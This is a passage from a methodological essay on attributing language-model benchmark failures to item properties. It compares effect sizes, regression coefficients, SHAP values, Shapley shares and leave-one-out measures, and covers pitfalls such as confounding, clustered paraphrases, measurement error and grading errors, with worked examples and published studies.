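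The selection test shows that an association can be useful for a particular decision, which neither regression can establish alone. But the test used the same problems as the regressions, so it doesn't show that the features would work on new problems.

### A difficulty level that loses its effect

In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on a benchmark of 1,440 logic problems in which a stronger counter-argument can overturn a conclusion. The benchmark has 12 tasks at 15 levels. Problems at higher levels have more complex structures, such as longer chains of inference, more competing arguments and more distractors.

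The models failed more often at higher levels. Qwen3.5-27B solved 58.8% of problems at the lowest five levels and 26.2% at the highest five, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model tested, solved 88.1% and 76.5%. But when Deveci and colleagues controlled for the structural properties of the problems, level no longer had a detectable effect in 11 of the 12 tasks.

Level still matters, because a higher level makes problems harder by changing their structure. Structure is therefore a mediator, and holding it fixed removes the effect that level has through it. The uncontrolled comparison tests whether a model will do worse on a level-15 problem than on a level-1 problem, while the controlled one tests whether level adds anything once the structure is known. An evaluator who wants to understand the failures should examine the structural properties, since "level 15" is only a label for a particular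 combination of them.

Failing to detect an effect of level also doesn't show that there is none. Level and structure are closely related by design. If the structural properties predicted 90% of the variance in level, the standard error for level would be about 3.2 times as large as without them, and a moderate remaining effect could go undetected. A confidence interval would show how large an effect the data can rule out.

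The size of the association also depends on how failure is defined. One task asks for the status of several claims. From the lowest levels to the highest, the share of these problems that Qwen3.5-27B answered completely correctly fell from 72.5% to 10.0%, while its average partial score fell only from 95.1 to 84.5. With all-or-nothing grading, a problem with more claims offers more chances to fail, so the number of claims could predict failure even if no single claim were harder. Deveci and colleagues found that errors were associated with longer chains of inference and with claims whose status was undecided, rather than with the number of claims.

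Deveci and colleagues also tested one property by changing it directly. Each problem uses one of two rules for deciding which of two conflicting arguments is stronger. Most models did better under the "last-link" rule than under "weakest-link", but the benchmark generated the problems for each rule separately, so the two sets could differ in other ways. They therefore gave Qwen3.5-4B 60 weakest-link problems again under the last-link rule. Its success rate rose from 16.7% to 26.7%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 1.7 to 20.0 points. Switching 60 last-link problems to the weakest-link rule lowered its success rate from 23.3% to 20.0%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Both changes are in the same direction as the original comparison, and the first is moderate evidence that the rule itself makes a difference.

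### Searching for the best subset of features

The essay-scoring study by Baumartz and colleagues combines univariate effect sizes with a search for the features that predict best together. Human raters placed 668 student answers to tasks on medical topics in a higher or lower performance class. The study predicts that class from 203 scores given by automatic graders, mostly language models with grading prompts. Its results therefore show which automatic scores agree with human ratings, rather than which inputs a model fails on.

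An evolutionary algorithm searched for the best subset of scores. It trained a linear classifier on each of 5,000 candidate subsets, kept and recombined the successful subsets, and repeated this for 100 generations. Baumartz and colleagues report that a classifier on a small set of scores could reconstruct the human classes almost perfectly, and that scores for reasoning and content were the most predictive.

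A score's exclusion from the best subset is weak evidence that the score is uninformative. Several graders produce an overall score and separate scores for content, language and structure. Once the subset includes one of these scores, the others may add little, even if each has a large Cliff's delta.

A search over hundreds of thousands of subsets also favours those that happen to fit the test answers. The winning subset's measured accuracy is therefore too high unless the final test uses answers the search did not use. The same applies when an evaluator tries many sets of features and reports the regression with the highest ROC-AUC.

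### When the signs and rankings agreed

Coefficients and correlations usually had the same sign. On BEAR-Bench, the mean coefficient and mean correlation had the same sign for eight of the nine features, and the exception, equations, was close to zero on both. In the study of queries, the signs matched for 16 of 21 features. These 16 included all eight features with a published coefficient above 0.2 in absolute value, and none of the other five had a correlation stronger than 0.153.

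Rankings were less stable. On BEAR-Bench, answer length, science and Russian are the top three properties by coefficient, correlation, SHAP value and average size of the z-statistics, but each measure puts them in a different order. The gaps between them are small enough that the shape of a distribution or the choice of models to average can change the order. Reporting these three as a leading group would be safer than naming a single most important property.

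A feature's sign could be misleading even when the measures agreed on it. In the study of queries, input length and number of clauses are two of the eight features with large, consistent coefficients. Both coefficients are negative, probably because the inputs for the safest questions included passages.

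## When can all three measures point to the wrong property?

The univariate effect size, the regression coefficient and the SHAP value all come from the same table of items, features and outcomes. If the table mixes different kinds of items, contains wrong labels or leaves out a cause of failure, all three can point to a property that has little to do with why the model fails.

### Items pooled from benchmarks of different difficulty

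Suppose an evaluator combines 500 questions from an easy benchmark, where most prompts are long, with 500 from a hard one, where most are short:

| | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmark | 10 of 100 failed (10%) | 80 of 400 failed (20%) |
| Hard benchmark | 240 of 400 failed (60%) | 70 of 100 failed (70%) |
| Both together | 250 of 500 failed (50%) | 150 of 500 failed (30%) |

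The failure rate is 10 percentage points higher for long prompts on each benchmark, but 20 points lower for them in the combined table. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, occurs because most of the short prompts come from the hard benchmark.

If length is the only feature, the three measures are wrong by the same amount. The univariate effect size and the standardized coefficient of a long prompt are both −0.42. The SHAP value is −0.42 for every long prompt and +0.42 for every short one. Boosted trees would give the same values, and 1,000 new questions with the same mix would too, apart from sampling error. Length alone would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.60 on those questions, so the failure predictor would also pass the held-out test.

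The remedy is to add a dataset effect, a yes-or-no column for each benchmark except one. The regression then compares long and short prompts from the same benchmark, and the coefficient for long prompts becomes +0.57, or +0.28 after standardization. Without these columns, length still helps to flag failures in the same mix of questions, but its coefficient would have the wrong sign if all the questions came from one benchmark.

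### Languages with different questions

A dataset effect can't help if the property never varies within a dataset. *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) tested web-searching models on 423 questions in 13 languages. Fluent speakers wrote the questions for each language from scratch, so no question appears in two languages. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 60% of the Vietnamese questions correctly but only 13% of the German ones. Aji and colleagues warn that this gap doesn't necessarily mean the models are worse at German, because the German questions may be harder. A regression with a column for German would attribute the failures to the language either way.

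Testing people on the same questions gives some idea of how hard they are. Native speakers answered ten questions in each of three languages, without help from a language model:

| Language | People | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Thai | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Vietnamese | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The Thai questions may be hard for everyone, while the Indonesian ones look harder for the model than for people. But with ten questions per language, differences this large could easily be due to chance, and some of the people may have been better searchers than others.

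Comparing two models on the same questions is more informative. With their own search tools, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 10 of the 35 Spanish questions and Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 7, but on the 35 Korean questions Sol answered 1 and Gemini answered 9. A difficulty that affects both models equally can't explain this reversal. When Aji and colleagues gave both models the same external search tool, each answered 5 of the Korean questions. Much of the Korean gap therefore seems to come from the search tools, which a table of question features wouldn't include.

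### Repeated items and paraphrases

Suppose an evaluator writes ten paraphrases of each of 400 questions. The table has 4,000 rows, but a model that fails one version of a question will often fail the others. Ordinary standard errors assume that the rows are independent, so they are too small by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ_x × ρ_y),

where m is the number of versions of each question, ρ_x is the correlation of the feature between two versions of the same question, and ρ_y is the same correlation for the outcome.

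The number of reasoning steps is the same in every paraphrase, so ρ_x is 1. If ρ_y is 0.5, the standard error for steps is too small by a factor of 2.3, and the 4,000 rows carry only as much information as about 730 independent rows. Among features that never vary between paraphrases and have no relation to failure, about 40% would have p-values below 0.05. Prompt length varies between paraphrases, so its standard error is less affected. If its ρ_x is 0.2, the factor is 1.4.

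Clustered standard errors correct for this by adding up the regression's errors within each question before estimating their variance. They leave the coefficients unchanged but widen the confidence intervals. They need at least several dozen clusters to be reliable.

Versions of one question should stay on the same side of the split between training and test data, as with the arithmetic expressions of Suau and colleagues. In *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that ask a model to classify software requirements, using two definitions of the classes. They started with 100 pairs of definitions and had a language model write 90 versions of each pair. They then used a random forest to predict how well five small models would classify with each version, based on its 124 linguistic features. The random forest explained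 42% of the variation in the models' scores, while a linear model explained 16%.

Motger and colleagues balanced their cross-validation by type of rewrite but don't mention grouping by original definition, so versions of the same pair were probably in both the training and test data. Some of the random forest's accuracy could then come from testing it on definitions that were also in its training data, and it may be less accurate on new ones.

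### Mixed models and features that depend on the outcome

If a table combines results from several language models, each question appears once per model. A mixed model adds a term for each question and each model:

log-odds of failure = b₀ + b₁ × steps + b₂ × length + question term + model term.

The question term represents difficulty that the features don't explain. The software assumes that the question terms come from a normal distribution and estimates its spread, so the standard error for steps depends mainly on the number of questions, not the number of rows. Fitting an ordinary coefficient for every question would make the effect of steps impossible to estimate, because the number of steps never varies within a question. The software also assumes that the question terms are unrelated to the features, so it doesn't remove confounding by an unrecorded property such as an obscure topic.

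Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, used a mixed model to study whether people skilled at using AI get better results. They sampled about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations and based their main analysis on 20,969 of them. Language models rated each user's fluency on four levels and the task's complexity from 1 to 5, and looked for signs of failure.

Failures appeared in 24% of conversations at the lowest level of fluency and 64% at the highest. But the most fluent users also brought harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 compared with 1.5. The mixed model predicts success, so a negative coefficient means that failure is more likely:

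| Feature | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency, per level | +0.111 | 0.041 |
| Task complexity, per point | −0.517 | 0.021 |
| Length of conversation, per turn | −0.236 | 0.009 |

With complexity and length held fixed, higher fluency is associated with success. Going from the lowest to the highest fluency level adds 0.33 to the log-odds of success, but the accompanying 1.6-point increase in complexity subtracts 0.83.

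Adjusting for complexity makes sense, but adjusting for conversation length is risky because people often write again when an answer is wrong. Suppose fluency had no effect on success, but fluent users liked to send more messages. A long conversation with a less fluent user would then usually mean that an answer had been wrong, while a fluent user might have kept writing out of habit. Among conversations of equal length, fluent users would have fewer failures, so the regression would give fluency a positive coefficient. The published coefficient of 0.111 is small enough that this bias could explain it.

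The fluency ratings have a similar problem, because the rating model read the whole conversation, including how the user reacted to mistakes. In a failure analysis, the length of the model's answer and the number of tool calls also depend partly on whether the model succeeded. An evaluator can avoid this problem by measuring features from the input alone.

Potts and Sudhof's mixed model includes a term for the conversation's subject area but not for the language model, although the language models used range from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4.1-mini. If fluent users had access to better language models, or used the service at different times from other users, some of the difference between language models could appear as an effect of fluency.

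### Features measured with error

Language models often label the features too, and their mistakes can shift importance from one feature to another. Take the running example with a correlation of 0.8 between steps and length, where steps have a coefficient of 0.50 and length has a coefficient of zero. Now suppose that the evaluator has only a language model's estimates of the number of steps. The reliability of these estimates is the share of their variance that reflects real differences in steps. If the errors are random, the three measures become:

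| Reliability | Effect sizes (steps, length) | Coefficients (steps, length) | Mean absolute SHAP (steps, length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.00 | 0.40, 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.27, 0.22 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.35, 0.40 | 0.19, 0.29 | 0.15, 0.23 |

When the estimated number of steps has a reliability of 0.5, all three measures rank length first, although length is unrelated to failure among prompts with the same true number of steps. Among prompts with the same estimate, longer ones still tend to need more steps, and the regression attributes the resulting difference in failure to length. A larger sample would make the ranking look more certain without correcting it.

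The evaluator can estimate the reliability by having two people or systems label the same items. If their errors are independent and similar in size, the correlation between the two sets of labels is the reliability. Using the same language model twice would probably overstate it, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. The evaluator can then divide both the effect size for steps and the correlation between steps and length by the square root of the reliability. This recovers the original values of 0.50 and 0.80, which give the correct coefficients when entered in the two-feature formula.

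This correction assumes random errors. Cui and colleagues had a language model decide whether each question had a given property, and told it to answer "no" when uncertain. The model will therefore label some questions that have the property as lacking it, especially when the property is subtle. This usually makes the difference between the two groups look too small.

### Errors in grading

Cui and colleagues found that an error in the reference answer was one of the top five properties for school mathematics. It applied to 1% of the test questions, but these were about two standard deviations harder than the rest, the largest difference among the five. A model that solves such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the property predicts recorded failures without predicting mistakes by the model.

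Grading errors that depend on length are harder to notice. Suppose a model gets 75% of questions right whether the answers are short or long, but the grader rejects 2% of correct short answers and 12% of correct long ones. The recorded failure rates are 26.5% for short answers and 34% for long ones. All three measures would show that long answers predict failure, even though the grader is wrong on only about 5% of items overall.

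Grading errors could have affected BEAR-Bench, where the length of the reference answer had the largest average coefficient. People checked 200 of the grader's verdicts and disputed two, so its true error rate is unlikely to be above about 3.6%. In the worst case, every error would be a correct answer marked wrong in the half of the items with longer reference answers. That would raise the failure rate in this half by about 7 percentage points, which corresponds to a standardized coefficient of about 0.15 if the model fails half the items. If the checked verdicts were representative, grading errors explain at most a third of the published average coefficient.

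In *HyperBrowseComp*, each model graded its own answers. When Aji and colleagues tried different graders, overall accuracy changed by at most 0.8 percentage points. This suggests that the choice of grader has little effect on the averages, but errors could still be concentrated in one type of answer or cancel out between types. A better check would compare the grader's judgments with people's separately for short and long answers, including answers marked correct.

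### Testing a property by changing it

An experiment can rule out explanations that a table of failures can't. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a table of numbers with labelled rows and asked it to label further rows, in one reply and without tools. They tested five explanations for its poor results by changing the data:

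| Proposed cause | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping classes | Moved the classes apart | Slight improvement, still far behind standard methods |
| Text format hides the columns | Included the answer as a column | Nearly perfect at most table widths |
| Long decimals | Rounded to 1, 4 or 8 places | No effect |
| Too many rows to label at once | Split them over 2 or 4 requests | No improvement |
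| Too many columns | Varied the number of columns | Worse with more columns |

Extra columns usually bring new information or noise, so for the last test Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced the original columns with random weighted sums of them. This changes the number of columns while roughly preserving the information. In another version, they expanded two columns to as many as 64, so the extra columns contained nothing new. The accuracy of eight standard methods on the same data stayed level or improved as columns were added, so the data had not become harder to classify in general.

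But a wider table is also a longer text, so this test doesn't fully separate the number of columns from the length of the input. The model could copy an answer from a table with 60 other columns, which shows that it can find information in a text of that length, but combining information from many columns may be more sensitive to length than copying from one. The results also come mainly from a single model that Anthropic has since replaced.

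Garnelo and Czarnecki first checked whether the model had memorized the datasets. They removed all examples of one class from the labelled rows and asked the model to label those examples. A method that learns only from the prompt can't produce the missing label, but the model recovered it almost perfectly for two well-known datasets. Memorization could also distort a failure analysis. If the older questions on a benchmark are mostly short and the model has memorized them, short prompts will look easy.

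The study by Motger and colleagues is only partly an experiment, even though it used 9,000 rewrites. For each of 30 linguistic metrics, such as sentence length, they requested versions that minimized it, kept it the same or maximized it. Only 30.8% of the metrics moved as intended in both directions. Some could not decrease because each definition was already a single sentence. The analysis used the measured features of every version and ignored which change had been requested, so a feature could again appear to predict failure because it was correlated with another feature.

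The share of noun compounds, such as "system quality requirements", ranked first among the features. The rewrites targeted 30 other metrics, so the paper's advice to break up such compounds still needs a direct test. A better use of the data would be to compare the minimized and maximized versions of the same definition, for the metrics that the rewriting could control.

Cui and colleagues made this kind of direct comparison. On school mathematics and logic puzzles, every property they added to questions lowered average accuracy, and every property they removed raised it. The drops in school mathematics ranged from 9 to 46 percentage points, though the largest came from only five edited questions. They also had two language models solve each edited question from scratch to check that it had a valid answer.

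The main weakness is that the scores on the original questions came from older records, while those on the edited questions came from new runs. A difference in prompts or settings could have made the effect of adding properties look stronger and the effect of removing them look weaker, or the reverse. Such a difference is unlikely to explain why adding and removing properties had opposite effects.

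### A feature that predicted failure but didn't cause it

In the GPT-2 study by Moghadasi and Ghaderi, the feature with the largest effect size was on average about 56 times more active on failed prompts than on passed ones. To test whether it caused the failures, they subtracted its contribution from the model's internal state and reran the 45 prompts that mention "the keys". Accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4% (from three correct answers to two). If the feature were the cause, accuracy should have risen towards the 92.5% that the model achieved on the other prompts.

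The feature may be a by-product of processing the word "keys". The cause could also be spread over several features, or lie in an earlier layer of the model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi didn't test these possibilities.

This feature is an activation inside the model, not a property of the input, so the result doesn't rule out the word "keys" as a cause. The evidence for the word is fairly strong. A program generated the prompts by choosing names, places and objects from lists, so apart from the object, prompts with "the keys" should differ from the others only by chance. This makes the comparison between objects close to an experiment. The comparison doesn't show which property of the word causes the failures, but being plural is not enough, because the failure rate for "the flowers" was no higher than 16.2%.

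### What an edit must hold fixed

To test a property, an edit has to change it while leaving the other likely causes of failure alone. Because an added step usually brings extra words, these invented results for 400 questions include a version with only the words added:

| Version | Steps | Words | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | 3 | 60 | 25% |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 3 | 75 | 27% |
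| Step added | 4 | 75 | 35% |

Comparing the first and last versions gives an increase of 10 percentage points, but this includes the effect of the extra words. At equal length, the extra step raises the failure rate by 8 points. The control isn't perfect, since an irrelevant sentence may distract the model more than ordinary words would. A fourth version with an extra step and only 60 words would provide a second comparison. (The 10 points are the total effect of adding a step.)

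The language model, its settings and the grading should also be the same for every version, so the original questions have to be run again. Each edited question needs a correct reference answer, because a wrong one could make a correct response count as a failure. Measuring all the features again after editing helps confirm that the intended one changed and shows which others changed with it.

Finally, the evaluator should choose which questions to edit without looking at the original results. Many models give different answers to the same question on different runs. If a model has a 30% chance of passing each question and the evaluator edits only the questions the model failed, the model will pass about 30% of them the next time even if the edits do nothing.

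## How should such an analysis be run and reported?

Different methods can rank the same features very differently, so an evaluator could pick a ranking after seeing the results. Thompson (2009), in *Ranking Predictors in Logistic Regression*, ranked 11 predictors of obesity among 3,842 people in a US health survey by six methods. Age came first by one method and last by two others. An evaluator can avoid this by deciding, before fitting any model, which steps to follow and which result will count.

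### The procedure

1. State the purpose. If the aim is to flag risky inputs, the main result is the predictor's performance on held-out items. If it is to describe what matters, the main result is the set of coefficients.
2. Fix the features before looking at the failures, including any logarithms or cutoffs. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ORAgentBench*, rated 107 planning and scheduling tasks on six sources of difficulty while they were building the benchmark, before any agent had attempted them. An evaluator who needs to read failures to get ideas can read half the items and test the ideas on the other half.
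3. Inspect the correlation matrix and publish it. Without it, readers can't tell why the effect sizes and the coefficients differ.
4. Merge near-duplicates, such as word count and token count, or treat them as one group.
5. Report each univariate effect size with its confidence interval, along with the failure rate. Use the same items for every measure. Thompson dropped everyone with a missing answer, because otherwise each method might have ranked the predictors on a different set of people.
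6. Fit the joint regression, with a column for each source benchmark and standard errors clustered by question. Report each feature's standard deviation so that readers can convert the coefficients back to steps or words.
7. Compute SHAP values on a different type of model, such as boosted trees, averaged over refits. Name the version of SHAP.
8. Bootstrap whole clusters. Each draw should take a question with all its paraphrases and repeat steps 4 to 7. Report how often the ranks and signs change.
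9. Test the failure predictor on held-out items, again keeping clusters together, and compare it with a simpler predictor as well as with the base rate.

Step 8 includes signs because ranks can be stable even when signs are not. In the running example with 400 items and a correlation of 0.9, the coefficient for steps would be larger in absolute value than the one for length in about 99% of samples, but the coefficient for length would have the wrong sign in about one sample in eight.

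With only two features, the ranks can't even disagree. Under the normal model,

β_A² − β_B² = (d_A² − d_B²) / (1 − r²),

so the feature with the larger effect size always has the larger coefficient in absolute value. Matching ranks are therefore no evidence in this case, and the evaluator has to look at the sizes and signs. With three or more features, the orders can differ.

### Pruning correlated features

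The simplest way to handle correlated features is to drop some of them. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* uses a random forest to predict whether a language model will find the first mistake in a student's solution. It first drops features so that those remaining have pairwise Spearman correlations below 0.4 in absolute value.

Pruning makes the remaining importance values easier to read, but it removes the comparison the regression was meant to provide. If an analyst drops length from the running example, the coefficient for steps becomes 0.50, its univariate effect size. That coefficient then includes whatever length contributes, which a reader who sees only the pruned model may not realize.

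A cutoff of 0.4 is also strict. Two features with a correlation of 0.4 widen each other's confidence intervals by only about 9%, so dropping one removes a useful control for little gain in precision. But a pairwise cutoff can also miss exact overlap. If a total is the sum of seven unrelated parts that vary equally, its correlation with each part is only 0.38, although the parts determine it completely. The analyst can catch this by checking how well all the other features together predict each one.

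After pruning, the study ranked features by Gini importance, which adds up how much the forest's splits on a feature improve separation between the two outcomes. The most important feature, at 17.9%, was how closely the reference solution matched the student's work up to the mistake. Whether the model could solve the problem itself accounted for only 1.1%.

The paper chose the forest over a linear model because the forest had an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, of 0.996, compared with 0.572 for the linear model. But the paper treats this score as goodness of fit and describes no held-out test. A forest can score that well by memorizing its training items, so step 9 would be needed before the ranking could be trusted.

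### Grouping

An older study kept its correlated features and grouped them afterwards. Barbero Jiménez (2024), in *An Evaluation of LLM Code Generation Capabilities Through Graded Exercises*, tested GPT-4o-mini on 14,346 programming exercises from the website Codewars. Pruning could have removed either the share of users who completed an exercise, used as a sign of its difficulty, or the number who completed it, used as a sign that solutions might have leaked into the model's training data.

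Barbero Jiménez fitted a linear classifier, computed SHAP values with a version that allows for correlation between features, and summed their absolute values by feature group. Difficulty accounted for 46.6% of the total, possible leakage for 37.4% and programming language for 16%.

Grouping loses the distinction between properties in the same group, and the result depends on how the analyst assigns them. For instance, Barbero Jiménez acknowledges that part of the "leakage" share may reflect difficulty, because easy exercises have more completions. The percentages also measure each group's contribution to the predictions of a classifier that was right 74.88% of the time. They don't show that leakage caused 37.4% of the language model's successes.

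A group's SHAP importance also depends on whether the analyst adds the values before or after taking absolute values. In the running example at a correlation of 0.9, the mean absolute interventional SHAP values are 0.59 and 0.21, which add up to 0.80. If the analyst instead adds the two values for each prompt and then takes the absolute value, the group's mean is 0.41, because the two values usually have opposite signs and partly cancel. With conditional SHAP, the two methods give similar results, 0.43 and 0.41.

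### Blending

Li and colleagues combined joint and univariate results into one number for each difficulty rating. For each agent, they fitted a linear regression of failure on all six ratings, allowing no negative coefficients. They then added 78% of each rating's coefficient to 22% of its slope in a regression on that rating alone. They say they did this to stabilize the results for correlated ratings, and they call the results descriptive, not causal.

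The blend is more stable than the joint coefficients, but it is hard to interpret because it is neither a comparison across all tasks nor one between tasks that are otherwise alike. The paper also doesn't derive the weights of 0.78 and 0.22.

Forbidding negative coefficients hides more. In the running example, it gives 0.50 for steps and 0.09 for length at every correlation from 0.8 upwards, while the ordinary coefficient for length falls from 0 at a correlation of 0.8 to −0.77 at 0.95.

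It is better to publish both the univariate and the joint slopes, as one of the six ratings illustrates. "Constraint coupling", the degree to which a task's rules interact, had a fairly small joint coefficient. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to its correlation with two other ratings, and they note that, according to the agents' logs, invalid solutions often resulted from interacting rules. A large univariate slope beside the small joint one would have alerted readers to the possible effect of this correlation.

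### Shapley shares of explained variation

Shapley's formula can divide a model's overall fit, rather than a single prediction, among its features. The analyst refits the regression for every subset of features and applies the formula to the gains in fit. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban, 2026) traces this method to Lindeman, Merenda and Gold in 1980, whose initials give it the name LMG. Other researchers reinvented it as hierarchical partitioning and as dominance analysis.

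In *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*, Chang and Chen (2025) write out the case of three features, A, B and C. A's share is the average of three numbers: the fit of A alone, the average gain in fit from adding A to B or to C, and the gain from adding A to both.

For the running example, a convenient measure of fit is the squared group separation. This is the squared distance between the average failed item and the average passed item, in within-group standard deviations and allowing for correlation. With one feature it equals d², so steps alone give 0.25 and length alone gives 0.16. With both features it is d_A × β_A + d_B × β_B, which is 0.263 at a correlation of 0.9. The Shapley shares are

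steps: ½ [0.25 + (0.263 − 0.16)] = 0.177

length: ½ [0.16 + (0.263 − 0.25)] = 0.087.

Steps and length overlap heavily. Their separate values add up to 0.410, which is 0.147 more than their joint value, and either feature could account for that excess. LMG splits such a shared part equally between two features (*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, 2021). The shares don't show the direction of an effect, so length gets a positive share even though its coefficient is negative.

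For a logistic regression, the analyst needs a substitute for R². Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a measure that is the same as McFadden's R² for yes-or-no outcomes. It is 1 minus the ratio of the fitted model's log-likelihood to the base-rate predictor's, so it runs from 0 for the base rate to 1 for perfect prediction. The raw log-likelihood would give the same ranking, but the shares would not add up to the log-likelihood of the full model.

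An evaluator should also report the total fit, on a scale that ends at 1, next to the features' shares, because the shares can look substantial even when the fit is poor. In the running example, steps get 67% of the separation and length gets 33%, but if half the items fail, McFadden's R² for the two features together is only about 0.05.

Relative weights approximate dominance analysis without fitting a regression for every subset of features, which is slow when there are many. The analyst replaces the features with uncorrelated ones that are as close to them as possible, measures how much of the variation in the outcome each replacement explains, and divides that among the original features. Chang and Chen show that the results match dominance analysis exactly for two features but generally not for three or more. Critics have called the theory behind relative weights flawed, while Chang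 and Chen defend the method as one of several valid approximations.

### Leave-one-covariate-out

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) is the loss of fit when the analyst removes one feature and refits the model. With nine features, LOCO requires ten fits, compared with 511 for Shapley shares. In the running example, removing steps lowers the fit by 0.263 − 0.16 = 0.103, and removing length lowers it by 0.263 − 0.25 = 0.013.

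| | Effect size (95% interval, 400 items) | Coefficient (95% interval, 400 items) | Shapley share | Loss on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 0.50 (0.30 to 0.70) | 0.74 (0.29 to 1.19) | 0.177 | 0.103 |
| Length | 0.40 (0.20 to 0.60) | −0.26 (−0.71 to 0.19) | 0.087 | 0.013 |
| Both | | | 0.263 | 0.263 |

The two separate losses add up to only 0.116, but removing both features together gives a loss of 0.263. An evaluator who saw only the separate losses might conclude that neither property matters much. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) suggests building up a group of features one at a time, starting from the feature of interest. At each step, the analyst adds the feature most correlated with the group and computes the loss from removing the whole group. A sharp rise in this loss, such as from 0.013 to 0.263 here, shows that the features overlap.

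Each loss equals the squared coefficient times 1 − r², the share of the feature's variance that the other feature can't predict. Dividing the loss by that share gives what Verdinelli and Wasserman call normalized LOCO. In a linear model, normalized LOCO is the squared coefficient (0.54 for steps and 0.07 for length).

They recommend normalized LOCO over Shapley shares, which they consider computationally demanding and hard to interpret. They also ask why a feature's importance should depend on its performance in many small models that predict badly. The ordinary loss on removal is more useful to an evaluator deciding whether a feature is worth measuring, while the Shapley share suits a summary that has to add up to the total fit better.

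In a simulation with 21 features, Verdinelli and Wasserman found that standard random forests increasingly underestimated normalized LOCO as the correlation rose. Fitting a linear regression first and then a forest to its errors largely fixed this.

Confidence intervals are unreliable when the true loss is close to zero, so each end is extended outward by the outcome's standard deviation divided by √n. With 400 items, half of them failures, this moves each end by 0.025 in squared error, while steps and length together reduce the squared error by only about 0.015. Other constants would also work, but a small sample can't show whether a weak feature improves prediction.

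### Cases where both measures mislead

Verdinelli and Wasserman use identical features to show how correlation distorts two measures of a feature's importance: the effect of removing it and its Shapley share. In their example, a table has ten identical columns, each with a variance of 1, and the outcome is the first column plus noise. Removing the first column doesn't make predictions worse, because nine copies remain. Its Shapley share is 0.1, a tenth of the explained variance. Both measures make the only column in the formula look unimportant, and adding more copies would shrink its Shapley share further.

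Now suppose the outcome is the sum of the other nine columns plus noise. The explained variance is 81, and the first column gets a Shapley share of 8.1 although it isn't in the formula. (The paper's expression would give 100, but ten equal shares have to add up to 81.) LOCO is correctly zero for the first column, but it is also zero for each of the nine columns in the formula.

No other measure could recover the formula from a table that contains copies of the same property, and Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that the importance of a single copy can't be estimated. When properties are near-duplicates, the evaluator should state this limit and report the importance of the group.

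### Added value on held-out items

A feature can pass every significance test and still barely improve predictions. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 6,550 questions from 17 tasks, using documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. It measured document length, the share of the document that is relevant to the answer (scope), how widely the relevant passages are scattered (dispersion), and the number of dependent reasoning steps (depth).

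The logistic regression predicts the models' scores, so a negative coefficient means that failure is more likely. All three properties had negative coefficients, and the joint test gave a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

They then compared predictors on held-out questions, keeping all four models' scores for a question on the same side of each split. The loss is cross-entropy, which is lower when the predicted scores are closer to the actual ones:

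| Predictors | Held-out loss | Reduction from constant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (average score) | 0.4196 | |
| Length | 0.4171 | 0.60% |
| Length and the three properties | 0.4165 | 0.74% |
| Task and model | 0.3954 | 5.77% |
| Task, model and length | 0.3951 | 5.83% |
| Task, model, length and the three properties | 0.3928 | 6.38% |

Adding the three properties to task, model and length as predictors cut the loss by only 0.58%. An evaluator who already knows the task and the model would therefore gain little from measuring these properties to flag failures.

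The gain depends on what the simpler predictor already includes. When it included length but not task or model, adding the three properties cut the loss by 0.14%. Differences in difficulty between tasks probably obscured the effect of the properties. The effect became clearer once the regression compared questions from the same task.

The properties can still matter even if the cut in loss is small. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of scope within a task lowered the predicted score by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points for length. Measurement error may also have hidden part of the effect of depth, since two language models that labelled depth agreed exactly on only 65.6% of questions.

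The average also hides a difference in the direction of the effect between models. Greater scope went with lower scores for three models but with higher scores for Gemini 3.8 Flash (+1.55 points, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 2.68). Because every task appeared in the training data, the test doesn't measure how well the predictor would work on a new task.

### From pattern to next test

Before interpreting a pattern, the evaluator should check the confidence intervals. A coefficient can be called "near zero" only if its whole interval lies close to zero. The interval for length above, −0.71 to 0.19, is too wide to show whether the coefficient is near zero.

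Thompson's obesity data contain several of the patterns below. All six methods ranked being African American first or second among the predictors. Energy intake had the third-largest standardized coefficient, but on its own it ranked an obese person above a non-obese person only about 51% of the time. A likely reason is that energy intake overlaps with fat and protein intake, which supply part of that energy and were in the same regression.

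Age had a small coefficient, yet it ranked first on a measure that divides numeric features into bands. Obesity differed strongly in one age range and little elsewhere, a pattern that a straight line can't represent.

| Pattern | Likely reading | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| All three large, with the same sign | The property predicts failure even among items that are alike on the other features. A grading error or an unrecorded cause is still possible. | Repeat on new items, check the grading by hand, then edit the property. |
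| Univariate large, coefficient near zero | Another feature carries the same information, or the property acts through it. | Remove the correlated features one at a time to see which one restores the coefficient, then decide which could cause the other. |
| Univariate near zero, coefficient large | The property is a suppressor, or its effect cancels against that of a correlated feature. | Compare items that match on the correlated feature, and check how accurately that feature was measured. |
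| Univariate and coefficient have opposite signs | Correlated features or a mix of different item types reverse the comparison. | Check that both intervals exclude zero, then repeat the comparison within each benchmark, language and task format. |
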